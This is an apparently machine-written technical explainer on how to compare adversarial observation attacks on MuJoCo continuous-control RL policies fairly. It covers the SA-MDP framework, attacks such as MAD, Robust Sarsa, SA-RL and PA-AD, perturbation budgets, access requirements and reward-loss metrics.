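# Comparing Adversarial Attacks on Continuous-Control Agents Fairly: MuJoCo Tasks, Budgets, Timing, Attacked Agents and Reward-Loss Metrics

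## What is attacked, what the attacker may change, and what is scored

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward from later actions. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers, usually the torques of a robot's motors, and a large share of published experiments use a few simulated robots that hop, walk or run. Training yields a policy, in practice a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

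Small errors in those readings can ruin a policy's performance, and an adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for the most harmful ones. Researchers use attacks to estimate how badly a policy could fail and to test defences. Both uses require a strong attack, because a weak one makes a fragile policy look robust. Papers therefore often claim that a new attack beats the older ones. Whether such a claim holds depends on the robot, the policy under attack, the size of the permitted errors, the steps at which they may occur, the effort spent on tuning each attack, and the measure of damage.

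### The control loop and the simulator

A simulated robot moves in discrete time steps. At step t its body has a state s_t, the positions and velocities of its parts. The policy, written π, receives an observation of that state and returns an action a_t. The simulator works out the next state, and the task's scoring rule turns the move into a reward r_t. The loop repeats until the task's rules end the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode of T steps:

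G = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)

Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it as the sum of γ^t · r_t, with a discount factor γ below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Tests of attacks normally report the undiscounted sum. The policy under attack is the victim, and its weights stay fixed during the test. Its clean return is its average return without an attack, and its attacked return is its average return under a given attack.

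MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is the physics engine in this loop. It uses the positions and velocities of linked bodies, and the torques at their joints, to compute how the bodies move and the forces where they touch the ground. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, DeepMind acquired the engine in October 2021 and open-sourced it in 2022. Researchers commonly use it through the foundation's Gymnasium library, which *Gymnasium* (2024) presents as a common interface between environments and training algorithms. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models to around 2012 and describes them as unrealistic compared with actual robots. A collapse in return in these simulations is evidence about a policy and an attack, but only weak evidence about any physical machine.

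Each action holds for several physics steps. A full episode has 1,000 actions and lasts 8 seconds on two of the four tasks below (0.008 seconds per action) and 50 seconds on the other two (0.05 seconds per action). Episodes vary by chance because the environment adds a little noise to the starting pose and some policies draw their actions from a distribution, so testers average over many episodes.

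### Four robots and their scoring rules

Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, and Walker2d adds a second leg to the same design. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with one front and one back leg. Ant is a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. The rules in the table are the current defaults in the foundation's pages *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant*, but the observation sizes are the ones the attack literature uses. In the formulas, v is forward speed in metres per second, a is the vector of torques (each between −1 and 1), and F is the vector of contact forces, with each component limited to the same range.

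| Task | Observation size | Motors | Reward at each step | The episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | the torso sinks to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 rad (about 11°) |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m or tilt exceeds 1 rad (about 57°) |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | v − 0.1‖a‖² | never |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖² | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m |

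Episodes in all four tasks last at most 1,000 steps. Hopper also ends if any other state value leaves the range −100 to 100, and Walker2d and Ant also end if a value stops being finite. The constant 1 is a survival bonus that the robot receives while it counts as healthy. The observation leaves out the robot's forward position, so the policy has no measure of the distance travelled, even though most of the reward comes from distance.

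Because of the survival bonus, an attacker gains more by toppling a Hopper early than by freezing it, since a Hopper that stands motionless for 1,000 steps still earns about 1,000 points. A toppled Hopper keeps what it earned before the fall and earns nothing afterwards, which leaves a modest positive return. To push the score below zero, an attacker would have to make the Hopper travel backwards at more than 1 m/s without leaning or sinking past its limits. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports results consistent with this. The strongest of six attacks reduced the return of a Hopper agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, from 3,167 to 636. The standard deviation under that attack was only 9 over 50 episodes, so the robot probably fell at nearly the same point each time.

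HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, and its episodes never end early, so the robot can run backward for all 1,000 steps and lose reward at each one. In the same experiments, the victim's return was 7,117 without an attack, 489 under an older attack and −660 under the strongest attack. The torque penalty cannot account for all of the negative return, since it is only 0.6 a step, or 600 an episode, with all six motors at full torque. Zhang and colleagues confirm from the rollouts that the older attack makes the robot fail and stop, whereas the stronger one makes it move in the opposite direction.

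Ant's return is harder to interpret. Under attack, it fell from 5,687 to −872, and the rollouts again show the robot moving backwards. But running all eight motors at full torque incurs a penalty of 4 points per step, so an Ant thrashing in place could also finish far below zero. Walker2d's return is ambiguous too, because the strongest attack reduced it to 1,086, close to what a motionless walker would collect from the bonus alone. Telling whether a robot fell, stalled or reversed requires the episode lengths and distances as well as the return.

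A task's name does not determine its rules, because the environments have gone through versions v0 to v5 since 2016. Ant changed most. Its older version has 111 observations, made up of 27 positions and velocities and 84 contact forces. The Farama Foundation counts six force components for each of 14 links, and the older Gym documentation gives the same total. Version 4 dropped the contact forces by default, leaving 27 observations. Version 5 restored all but the six for the ground, which are always zero. That makes 105 observations, so a victim with 111 inputs cannot run on version 5. Even the version number may not determine the observation count, because EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page, which covers another implementation of the same tasks, lists 27 observations for both v4 and v5 and 111 for v3.

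Users have also reported a software fault in the older Ant. When v3 or earlier runs with a release of the mujoco-py interface above 2.0, the contact forces are always zero. Ordinary gradient training leaves the weights on an always-zero input at their random starting values. An attacker allowed to alter every input could then change 84 inputs whose weights were never trained, and part of the measured fragility would come from the fault.

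Changes to the other tasks are smaller. Up to v4, Walker2d's left foot had a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. In v5 both are 1.9, which changes how the body behaves. Before v5, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant gave the survival bonus even when the robot was unhealthy. Under the default rules, this adds at most one point, on the final step. The Farama Foundation treats results from v2 and v3 as interchangeable, and v4 as comparable with them except on Ant and the humanoid tasks. It reports that performance differs between v4 and v5 on most tasks, but that HalfCheetah behaves identically. It also warns that MuJoCo's exact behaviour shifts slightly between simulator releases because the order of floating-point operations changes.

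### The state-adversarial MDP

The standard model of a control task is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added one element, B, to obtain the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). For each true state s, B(s) is the set of states that the attacker may report in its place. One step runs as follows:

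1. The attacker sees the true state s and outputs a false one, ŝ = ν(s), which must lie in B(s).
2. The victim acts on the false state: it draws a from π(· | ŝ).
3. The simulator moves on from the true state: it draws s′ from p(· | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

In the MuJoCo experiments, B(s) is a box around s. Each coordinate of ŝ may differ from the true value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, after all coordinates are rescaled to a common scale. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. ŝ need not be a pose the robot could physically take, or be consistent with what the attacker reported at the previous step.

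For a fixed victim there is a worst attacker, and its effect on the victim's expected discounted reward V satisfies a recursive equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The attacker picks the false state whose resulting action does the most damage, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the true worst-case value. A computer can do this exactly on a small grid but not on a continuous state with 11 or 111 coordinates, so practical attacks approximate the minimum.

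The 2021 paper shows that, for the attacker, the frozen victim and the simulator together form an ordinary MDP. The attacker's action is the false state, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train an attacker. This result assumes that the victim has no memory, so for victims that remember earlier observations, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a memory too.

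They also show that the weakness does not have to come from a neural network. In their example, an agent moves on a grid with a goal worth +1 and traps worth −1, and its policy is a lookup table with no approximation error. Without an attack, the agent walks to the goal. An attacker that can report any neighbouring cell in place of the true one makes it walk into a trap repeatedly, because the right move in one cell can lead into a trap from a neighbouring cell.

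The worst-case attacker in the equation minimises discounted reward, but testers add up undiscounted reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, so over a 1,000-step episode the two criteria can favour different false states.

This example of one attacked step on Hopper uses the real task rules and budget of 0.075, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose the torso leans by 0.160 rad, and that during training the lean had mean zero and standard deviation 0.08 rad. The rescaled reading is then 2.0, and the attacker may report anything from 1.925 to 2.075, an error of at most 0.006 rad, or about a third of a degree. It may also shift each of the other ten readings by up to 0.075. Suppose the victim's thigh torque is a weighted sum of the 11 readings, with each weight either +0.8 or −0.8, and equals 0.30 at the true state. By shifting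 every reading by 0.075 in the direction that lowers the torque, the attacker reduces it by 11 × 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.66. The victim then applies −0.36, so its motor pushes in the opposite direction.

The simulator starts from the true lean of 0.160 rad, not the false one. It applies the torque of −0.36 for 0.008 seconds, and the lean grows to, say, 0.166 rad, where the correct torque would have reduced it to 0.158. The torso has moved forward 0.0156 m, a speed of 1.95 m/s, so the reward is about 2.95. Without the attack it would have moved 0.0160 m and earned 3.00, so the immediate loss is 0.05 points. At the next step the attacker starts again from the new true state, which the earlier false report affects only through the robot's posture. Seven steps of the same drift carry the lean past 0.2 rad and end the episode. If that happens at step 200, the victim loses 800 steps at about 3 points each,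 or about 2,400 points. Nearly all the loss comes from these later rewards, which an attack that minimised only the next reward would not take into account.

### Other targets, and what the attacker knows

An attacker could interfere elsewhere in the loop. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, separates three kinds of "disruptor". An observation disruptor alters what the agent receives, including the reward signal. An action disruptor alters the command on its way to the motors, and an environment disruptor alters the body or the world, such as by lengthening a torso from 0.3 to 0.5 or adding wind. A corrupted reward can mislead an agent that is still learning, but it has no effect on a victim with fixed weights that takes no reward as input.

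These attacks differ in what they can change. An observation attack, as described by the SA-MDP, can only cause actions that the victim would choose for some state in B(s), so it can do little if the victim's output hardly varies across B(s). An action attack alters the torque directly, however steady the victim's output. A dynamics attack leaves the observation and the command intact but changes the command's effect. A budget of 0.1 means something different in each case, and attacked returns from one kind of attack can't be used to rank attacks of another kind. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2021 that the phrase "robust reinforcement learning" is ambiguous, because some authors use it for robustness to worst-case dynamics, where the agent still observes the true state.

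Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack uses the victim's weights or gradients, typically to compute which change in the observation changes the action most. Some gradient attacks also need the value network from the victim's training, which the victim does not use when it acts and which its owner may have discarded. A black-box attack requires only observing or running the victim. One black-box method tested by Zhang and colleagues records 100 episodes of the victim's behaviour, trains an imitator on them, attacks the imitator, and feeds the resulting false observations to the real victim. Their own learned attack does not use the weights, but it must repeatedly run the victim under perturbation and observe the reward each time. In the SA-MDP, even a black-box attacker can read the true state at every step, which would be a high level of access outside a simulator.

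An attack with less access to the victim can be stronger than one with more. On the undefended HalfCheetah, the black-box learned attack reduced the victim's reward to −660, while a white-box attack that maximises the change in the victim's action reduced it only to 1,836. On Ant, the same white-box attack was stronger, reducing the reward to 1,759, compared with 3,668 for the black-box imitator method. A comparison therefore has to report each attack's access as a separate condition, along with the number of interactions with the victim it used.

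### The meaning of "stronger"

J(ν) is the victim's expected return under attack ν, averaged over starting poses and any randomness in the victim or the attacker. Attack A is stronger than attack B if J(A) is lower than J(B) for the same victim, on the same version of the same task, under the same constraints on what the attacker may change and when. Every J(ν) is also an upper bound on the victim's worst-case return, since a stronger attack may exist.

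Attacks should be compared on the same victim, which is easy to overlook when results come from different papers. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO-trained Walker2d victim with Robust Sarsa, which learns a value function for the victim, and reduced its reward to 914. In 2021, they introduced the learned attack, which reduced the reward of a PPO-trained Walker2d victim to 1,086 with the same budget of 0.05. The older attack's lower figure doesn't show that it is stronger, because the victims evidently differed. Random noise left the first with a reward of 4,480 and the second with 3,007. When Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on the 2021 victim, the learned attack was stronger, leaving an average reward of 1,086 compared with 1,336 for Robust Sarsa.

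## How the compared attacks work and what each one needs

At every time step, an observation attack takes the true state s and chooses a false state ŝ from the allowed set B(s). The eight standard attacks, all published by 2021, differ in how they score a candidate ŝ and what they need to compute that score.

### Random noise and gradient steps

Uniform random noise is the simplest attack. It draws the error in each coordinate independently from the range −ε to ε and needs no knowledge of the victim. An attack that searches for harmful errors should do more damage, so random noise serves as a floor. In the Hopper example above, the worst combination of errors moved the thigh torque by 0.66. Uniform noise with the same budget moves it by about 0.11 (one standard deviation), in a direction that changes randomly from step to step.

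The label "random" covers more than one attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used a harsher version on Atari games that shifts every coordinate by the full ε and randomises only the sign. In the Hopper example, this version would raise the standard deviation of the torque from 0.11 to 0.20.

Most of the other attacks follow a gradient. An attacker who holds the victim's weights can compute how any score J, such as the size of the change in the victim's action, varies with each coordinate of the observation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step:

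ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J)

Each coordinate moves by ε in the direction that raises J. If J is linear in the observation, as in the Hopper example, this step reaches the exact maximum within the box. Real policies are nonlinear, so stronger versions use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the result back into the box after each one. The gradient attacks below all use these gradient steps and differ mainly in J.

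### The critic-based attack

Many training algorithms fit a critic alongside the policy. A critic of the form Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, define the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q, and define an attack as any perturbation that makes the worst action more likely. Against DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy together with such a critic, their simpler attack works by sampling:

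1. Add several random noise vectors to the true state s, which gives several candidate false states.
2. Run the policy on each candidate to see which action it would cause.
3. Use the critic to estimate the value of each of those actions in the true state s.
4. Report the candidate whose action has the lowest value.

Step 3 uses the true state because the body is in that state, whatever the victim observes. The attack needs no gradients, but it must query the policy and the critic many times for every real step. As printed, the algorithm multiplies ε by noise between −0.5 and 0.5, so no coordinate moves by more than half of ε.

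For discrete actions, Pattanaik and colleagues replace the sampling with a gradient that raises the probability of the worst action. Earlier attacks lowered the probability of the best action, which may only push the agent towards its second-best choice. With continuous actions and a deterministic policy, the corresponding attack minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) over ŝ. A gradient attack does this by differentiating through the critic and then through the policy.

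The accuracy of the critic limits how well the attack can work. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the agent has trained long enough for its Q values to be close to optimal. But a trained victim takes nearly the same action every time it visits a state, so its critic has seen few examples of the bad actions that the attack needs to rank. PPO's value network can't score actions at all, because it estimates only V(s), the value of a state. Sun and colleagues left the attack out of their MuJoCo comparison for this reason. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported results against PPO victims for a critic attack "based on" the method, so they must have adapted it in some way. A paper that includes this baseline should state which critic it used and how.

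### Maximal action difference

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't depend on the critic from the victim's training. The simpler one, maximal action difference (MAD), searches for the false state that changes the victim's behaviour most. Sun and colleagues call this attack MaxDiff.

A PPO policy outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean μ(s) that depends on the observation and a covariance Σ that doesn't. MAD maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the policy's output at s and at ŝ. With a shared Σ, the divergence reduces to

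½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

This is a squared distance between two torque vectors that gives more weight to motors the policy normally varies less. At ŝ = s, the distance is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, so the search has to start from a randomly displaced point.

The motivation comes from a theorem in the same paper. It bounds the largest loss of value that any attacker in B(s) can cause by α · D, where D is the largest total variation distance (a number from 0 to 1) between the victim's action distributions at a true state and at an allowed false one. The constant is

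α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

A policy whose actions barely change under attack therefore can't lose much, but a large change in actions can also be harmless. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and per-step rewards between −3 and 3, α is about 59,400, while discounted value can only range from −300 to 300. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.01.

MAD's main weakness is that its objective contains no reward. In the Hopper example, the attacker could push the thigh torque from 0.30 down to −0.36 or up to 0.96. Both change the torque by 0.66, so they score equally under MAD's objective, although one may topple the robot while the other speeds it up. The random starting point determines which one the attack produces, and the result may change from one step to the next.

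### Robust Sarsa

The other attack from 2020, Robust Sarsa, uses the reward. Like a critic-based attack, it minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), but it trains its own Q for the frozen victim. It is named after Sarsa, a standard learning rule that uses the sequence state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker runs the victim without perturbing it, records these sequences, and fits a network so that Q(s, a) matches r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state and action.

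The word "robust" refers to an additional penalty. The attack follows the slope of Q with respect to the action, and a network fitted only to the few actions the victim takes can have an erratic slope next to them. Training therefore also penalises the largest change in Q within a small neighbourhood of each recorded action:

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over a″ near a of [Q(s, a″) − Q(s, a)]²

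The attacker has to set the weight λ and the neighbourhood size, and the best values differ between victims. Once the network is trained, the attacker runs PGD on ŝ at every step, with gradients through both Q and the policy.

Robust Sarsa needs the victim's weights, unperturbed episodes, and the reward at each step. But it works on victims without a usable critic, and it can distinguish a harmful change of torque from a harmless one of the same size.

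### The Snooping transfer attack

All the gradient attacks described so far need the victim's weights. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) considered an attacker who can only eavesdrop on the victim. The attacker trains a substitute model on the recorded data and computes false observations that fool the substitute. The attack relies on transfer, which means that inputs that fool one network tend to fool another trained on the same task.

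The version in the MuJoCo literature applies MAD to an imitator of the victim. Zhang and colleagues chose the imitator because it was the strongest substitute in the original paper, and they attacked at every step.

The imitator had the same network structure as the victim, so the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its weights. An attacker who had to guess the architecture might do worse. The imitator also learns only from states that the unperturbed victim visits. Once the attack pushes the robot into an unusual pose, the imitator is extrapolating, and its gradients may no longer resemble the victim's.

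### Why attacking each step separately can miss the worst outcome

The attacks described so far all choose each ŝ without planning for the next one. Sun and colleagues call such attacks "myopic". In their example of an agent near a trap, a myopic attacker only keeps the agent from its best action at the current step, whereas the strongest attacker leads it towards the trap. They also construct small decision problems in which the myopic choice is provably wrong. The following numbers are invented but satisfy the conditions of one of these proofs.

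A victim chooses between two paths at a fork. One leads to an exit with a reward of 10. The other leads to a bridge, where the victim either crosses safely for a reward of 100 or falls into a trap for a reward of −100. Without an attack, the victim takes the bridge path with probability 0.6 and then crosses safely with probability 0.9. The expected reward is therefore 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 at the bridge and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52 for the whole task. The attacker can report false states to shift the probability of taking the bridge path by up to 0.4 and the probability of crossing safely by up to 0.6.

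On the bridge, the best attack cuts the chance of a safe crossing from 0.9 to 0.3, which reduces the value of the bridge to −40. At the fork, the victim's value function gives 80 for the bridge and 10 for the exit, so an attack that uses this function steers the victim away from the bridge. The probability of taking the bridge path falls to 0.2, and the victim's expected return is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 10 = 0. An attacker that plans ahead instead always sends the victim to the bridge, even though the victim's value function rates that path higher, and the expected return is −40.

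A critic-based attack fails here because Q(s, a) includes all later rewards but is calculated as if the victim will behave normally after the current step. The figure of 80 is therefore correct only if the attacker leaves the victim alone on the bridge. Robust Sarsa has the same problem because it trains its value function on unperturbed episodes. MAD fails because its objective, measured by total variation, gives the same score to a shift of 0.4 towards the bridge and a shift of 0.4 away from it.

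An attacker can correct the value-based error by re-estimating the value function with the attack running. In the example, the second estimate gives −40 for the bridge, and the attack then steers the victim towards it. In a finite problem, repeating the estimate and the attack update until nothing changes finds the worst-case attacker. This is policy iteration, a classical method for solving MDPs. Methods that learn an attack by reinforcement learning approximate the same solution.

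For each of four families of objective, Sun and colleagues prove that there is at least one task and one victim for which the objective permits an attack weaker than the worst case. The four families are lowering the probability of the best action, raising the probability of the worst, minimising Q, and maximising the difference in behaviour. Only experiments can show how much a myopic attack loses on Hopper or Ant. The HalfCheetah rollouts, in which Robust Sarsa made the robot stop and the learned attack made it run backwards, fit the theory. To make a running robot reverse, an attacker must keep attacking after the robot has slowed, and a value function that assumes the victim will recover gives a poor estimate of the effect of doing so.

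### Planning with a learned model

Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, plan several steps ahead without training an attack policy. Their method has two stages. The attacker first fits a network f to recorded transitions, so that f(s, a) predicts the next state. It then chooses a state that would be bad for the victim, such as a pose in which the robot has fallen, and searches for the sequence of false observations that brings the predicted body closest to it:

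minimise Σ_k ‖s_k − s_target‖², where s_(k+1) = f(s_k, π(ŝ_k)) and each ŝ_k lies in B(s_k)

The sum runs over a planning horizon of several steps. PGD adjusts all the ŝ_k at once, using gradients that pass through the model and the victim's policy at every step. The attacker can therefore accept an action that is harmless or even helpful to the victim now if it leads to a fall later.

The method needs the victim's weights and recorded transitions, but it doesn't need rewards because it uses a target state instead. The tester has to choose that target, and how much the attack lowers the return depends on how much reward the victim loses by being there. A fallen pose is a sensible target for Hopper, whose episode ends when it falls, but a poor one for HalfCheetah, which loses more by running backwards than by lying still. No single pose describes running backwards. The attack is also limited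 by the length of the horizon and the accuracy of f, since errors in the predicted state accumulate from step to step.

### SA-RL: training the attacker by reinforcement learning

The learned attack from 2021 needs neither a target state nor a model of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues call it the "optimal" attack, and Sun and colleagues call it SA-RL. It works because a frozen victim and the simulator together form an ordinary MDP for the attacker.

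The argument follows from one step of the control loop. The attacker chooses the false state ŝ but not the victim's action a, so the probability of the next state s′ is an average over the actions that ŝ may cause:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The right-hand side depends only on the current state s and the attacker's choice ŝ, so the attacker's problem is an MDP in which ŝ is the action and p̂ gives the transition probabilities. This holds only if the victim is fixed, because a victim that kept learning would change π, and therefore p̂, while the attacker was learning.

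The attacker's reward at each step is −r, so maximising its total reward minimises the victim's return, and the optimal policy in the merged MDP is the worst-case attacker. The formal version also gives the attacker a large negative reward for reporting any ŝ outside B(s), so an optimal attacker never does. The recursive equation for the worst-case value in the previous section is this MDP's standard optimality equation multiplied by −1, which turns the maximum into a minimum.

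Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is an easier kind of problem than finding the best policy against a fixed attack. Zhang and colleagues show that training the victim against a fixed attacker gives a partially observable MDP, in which the best policy may need to remember its whole history. Such MDPs are much harder to solve than fully observable ones.

In practice, the attacker is a small neural network, and training repeats the following loop:

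1. The attacker reads the true state s and samples a perturbation vector Δ with one number for each observed quantity.
2. The algorithm adds Δ to s and clips the result so that every coordinate stays within ε of its true value. This replaces the large penalty.
3. The victim acts on the clipped state, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state s′.
4. The algorithm stores (s, Δ, −r, s′).
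5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker to make profitable perturbations more likely.

Training uses only the rewards that result from the victim's actions, not the actions themselves. This lets the attacker discover strategies that no one wrote into an objective, such as making a Hopper fall early so that it stops earning its survival bonus.

SA-RL has to search a large space. Δ has 11 coordinates on Hopper and 111 on Ant, and an untrained attacker explores them blindly. Sun and colleagues observe that SA-RL does about as much damage as random noise at the start of training. They trained each attacker for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and for 5 million on Ant. On the three smaller tasks, that is as many steps as Zhang and colleagues used to train the victims.

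### PA-AD: a director and an actor

PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) keeps the reinforcement learning but shrinks the search. Sun and colleagues start from the observation that a false state harms the victim only through the action it causes. Ant has 111 observed quantities but only 8 motors, so an attacker could decide what it wants the motors to do and leave the choice of false state to a separate calculation. PA-AD divides the work in this way:

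1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning with reward −r, reads the true state and outputs a desired change in the victim's behaviour.
2. The actor, which is a gradient-based optimiser and not a trained network, searches B(s) for the false state that comes closest to producing that change.
3. The victim acts on the false state, the simulator moves on, and the director learns from the result.

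The director's MDP again includes the victim and the simulator, and now also the actor. On the MuJoCo tasks, the director outputs one number per motor, whereas SA-RL outputs one per observed quantity.

The paper develops its theory for a finite set of actions, where the victim's behaviour in a state is a list of probabilities. The director chooses a direction in which to shift these probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Using the full budget does not rule out the strongest attack, because the paper proves that some worst-case attack always lies on the outer boundary of the behaviours the attacker can cause. The proof uses the fact that steadily shifting probability from one mix of actions to another in a single state changes the victim's value in only one direction. For example, if making a bad action slightly more likely lowers the victim's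 value, making it much more likely lowers the value at least as much.

Torques don't behave like probabilities. A thigh torque of −0.10 might topple a Hopper while −0.36 swings the leg into a stable position, so the most extreme torque need not be the worst. For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues therefore describe a different actor. The director names a target action â, and the actor minimises the distance to it:

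ŝ = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − â‖

If the victim samples its actions, the attack uses the mean of the action distribution in place of π(ŝ). Another variant also matches the spread by minimising the divergence between the victim's action distribution and a normal distribution centred on â.

Sun and colleagues justify the continuous version by experiment and give no separate proof, but a short argument supports it when the victim is deterministic. Suppose the worst-case attacker would report a false state ŝ* in state s, which makes the victim take the action π(ŝ*). The director can name exactly this action as its target, and an exact actor then finds a false state that produces it. This need not be ŝ*, since the same action leads to the same reward and next state. The best director therefore does as much damage as the worst-case attacker.

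The argument assumes an exact actor, but the paper's implementation uses a single FGSM step, which shifts every reading by the full ε. If the director in the Hopper example sets a target torque of −0.10, an exact actor would shift each reading by about 0.045. The FGSM actor shifts each reading in the right direction, but by 0.075, and produces −0.36. It cannot produce most intermediate torques. Sun and colleagues note that PGD could improve the attack but would require more computation.

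The PA-AD paper is also unclear about which actor produced its MuJoCo results. Its text attributes them to the target-action version, but its sensitivity test on Ant and Walker2d varies λ, a weight that exists only in the direction-based version. The actor in that version maximises the size of the change plus λ times its alignment with the director's choice. At λ = 1, the test gives the same returns as the main results, −2,580 on Ant and 804 on Walker2d. The two actors can choose different false states for the same victim, so anyone re-running PA-AD should check which objective the released code uses and report it.

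Because PA-AD uses the victim's gradients, even an untrained director produces large changes in the victim's actions. At the start of training, PA-AD therefore resembles MAD, whereas SA-RL resembles random noise. PA-AD also trains faster than SA-RL, taking 3.76 hours per attacker instead of 4.88 on Ant and 1.46 instead of 1.92 on Walker2d.

### Optimal formulation and optimal result

Three of the papers call their attacks "optimal", in different senses. Pattanaik and colleagues prove that their objective maximises the probability of the worst action at a single step. The fork example shows that an attack can do this perfectly and still miss the worst outcome over an episode. Zhang and colleagues put the word in quotation marks because a neural network trained by PPO only approximates the optimal attacker in their theory.

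Sun and colleagues say an attack has an optimal formulation if every exact solution of its objective gives the victim the lowest possible value in every state, for any task, victim and budget. SA-RL meets this definition, and so does PA-AD in the finite-action setting. The counterexamples show that MAD and the value-based attacks don't. The definition applies only to the attack's objective, which a learned attacker may still solve badly.

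An attack's reported results reflect several approximations to its formulation. The attacker's network can represent only some policies, PPO may converge to a mediocre one, and training stops after a fixed number of steps. PA-AD also uses an inexact actor and, when the victim samples from a finite set of actions, replaces the exact objective with a relaxed one. Sun and colleagues argue that poor exploration weakens an attack more than this relaxation does, and cite the comparison with SA-RL as evidence.

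The gap was large on MountainCar, a task with only two state variables and a minimum return of −200. With the same number of training steps, SA-RL reduced the victim's return to −128 and PA-AD reduced it to −199.45. Although SA-RL's formulation is optimal, it fell far short of the worst case on a problem much smaller than Hopper. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the task's sparse rewards, which give a learner little feedback until it finds something that works. On CartPole, which is also small, the two attacks converged to the same return.

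The MuJoCo results allow a similar check. If two attacks both reached the worst case on the same victim, their attacked returns would be equal, apart from sampling error and the effect of discounting. On the undefended Ant, SA-RL reduced the return to −872 and PA-AD reduced it to −2,580, so SA-RL fell well short of the worst case. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL reduced the return to −660 and PA-AD only to −356, so PA-AD fell short. A theorem about an attacker's objective therefore doesn't show that the trained attacker has found a victim's worst case.

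### What each attack uses

The table lists what each attack needs in its usual form against MuJoCo victims. "Policy gradients" means the attacker can differentiate the victim's policy, which in practice requires its weights. All eight attacks also need to read the true state and replace it before it reaches the victim.

| Attack | Victim's weights or gradients | Value function | Environment interaction before the test | Rewards | Training before the test | Computation per step |
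|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | None | None | No | None | One random draw |
| Critic-based | Policy gradients, or many queries to the policy | The victim's own critic | None | No, the critic summarises them | None | Several gradient steps, or one policy and critic evaluation per sample |
| MAD | Policy gradients | None | None | No | None | Several gradient steps |
| Robust Sarsa | Policy gradients | Trains its own | Unperturbed episodes | Yes | Value function | Several gradient steps through policy and value function |
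| Snooping (imitator) | None, but the architecture in the MuJoCo tests | None | 100 recorded episodes | No | Imitator | Several gradient steps on the imitator |
| Weng and colleagues | Policy gradients | None, uses a target state | Recorded transitions | No | Dynamics model | Gradient steps through a plan of several time steps |
| SA-RL | None | Only while training | Millions of perturbed steps | Yes | Attack policy | One network evaluation |
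| PA-AD | Policy gradients | Only while training | Millions of perturbed steps | Yes | Director | One network evaluation and at least one gradient step |

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe only the first of these requirements. MAD needs the victim's weights but no interaction or rewards. SA-RL doesn't need the weights, but it needs millions of steps in which it perturbs the victim and receives the reward. Neither attack requires strictly more access than the other. An outsider with a stolen copy of a policy and no simulator could run MAD but not SA-RL, while someone with a sealed controller on a test bench might be able to run SA-RL but not MAD.

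The two attacks also need computation at different times. SA-RL takes a lot of computation to train, but at test time it needs only one pass through a small network. MAD needs no training but runs a search at every step. The search time matters little in a simulator, which pauses until the attack finishes. On a physical Hopper that issued a command every 0.008 seconds, the multi-step searches might not finish in time.

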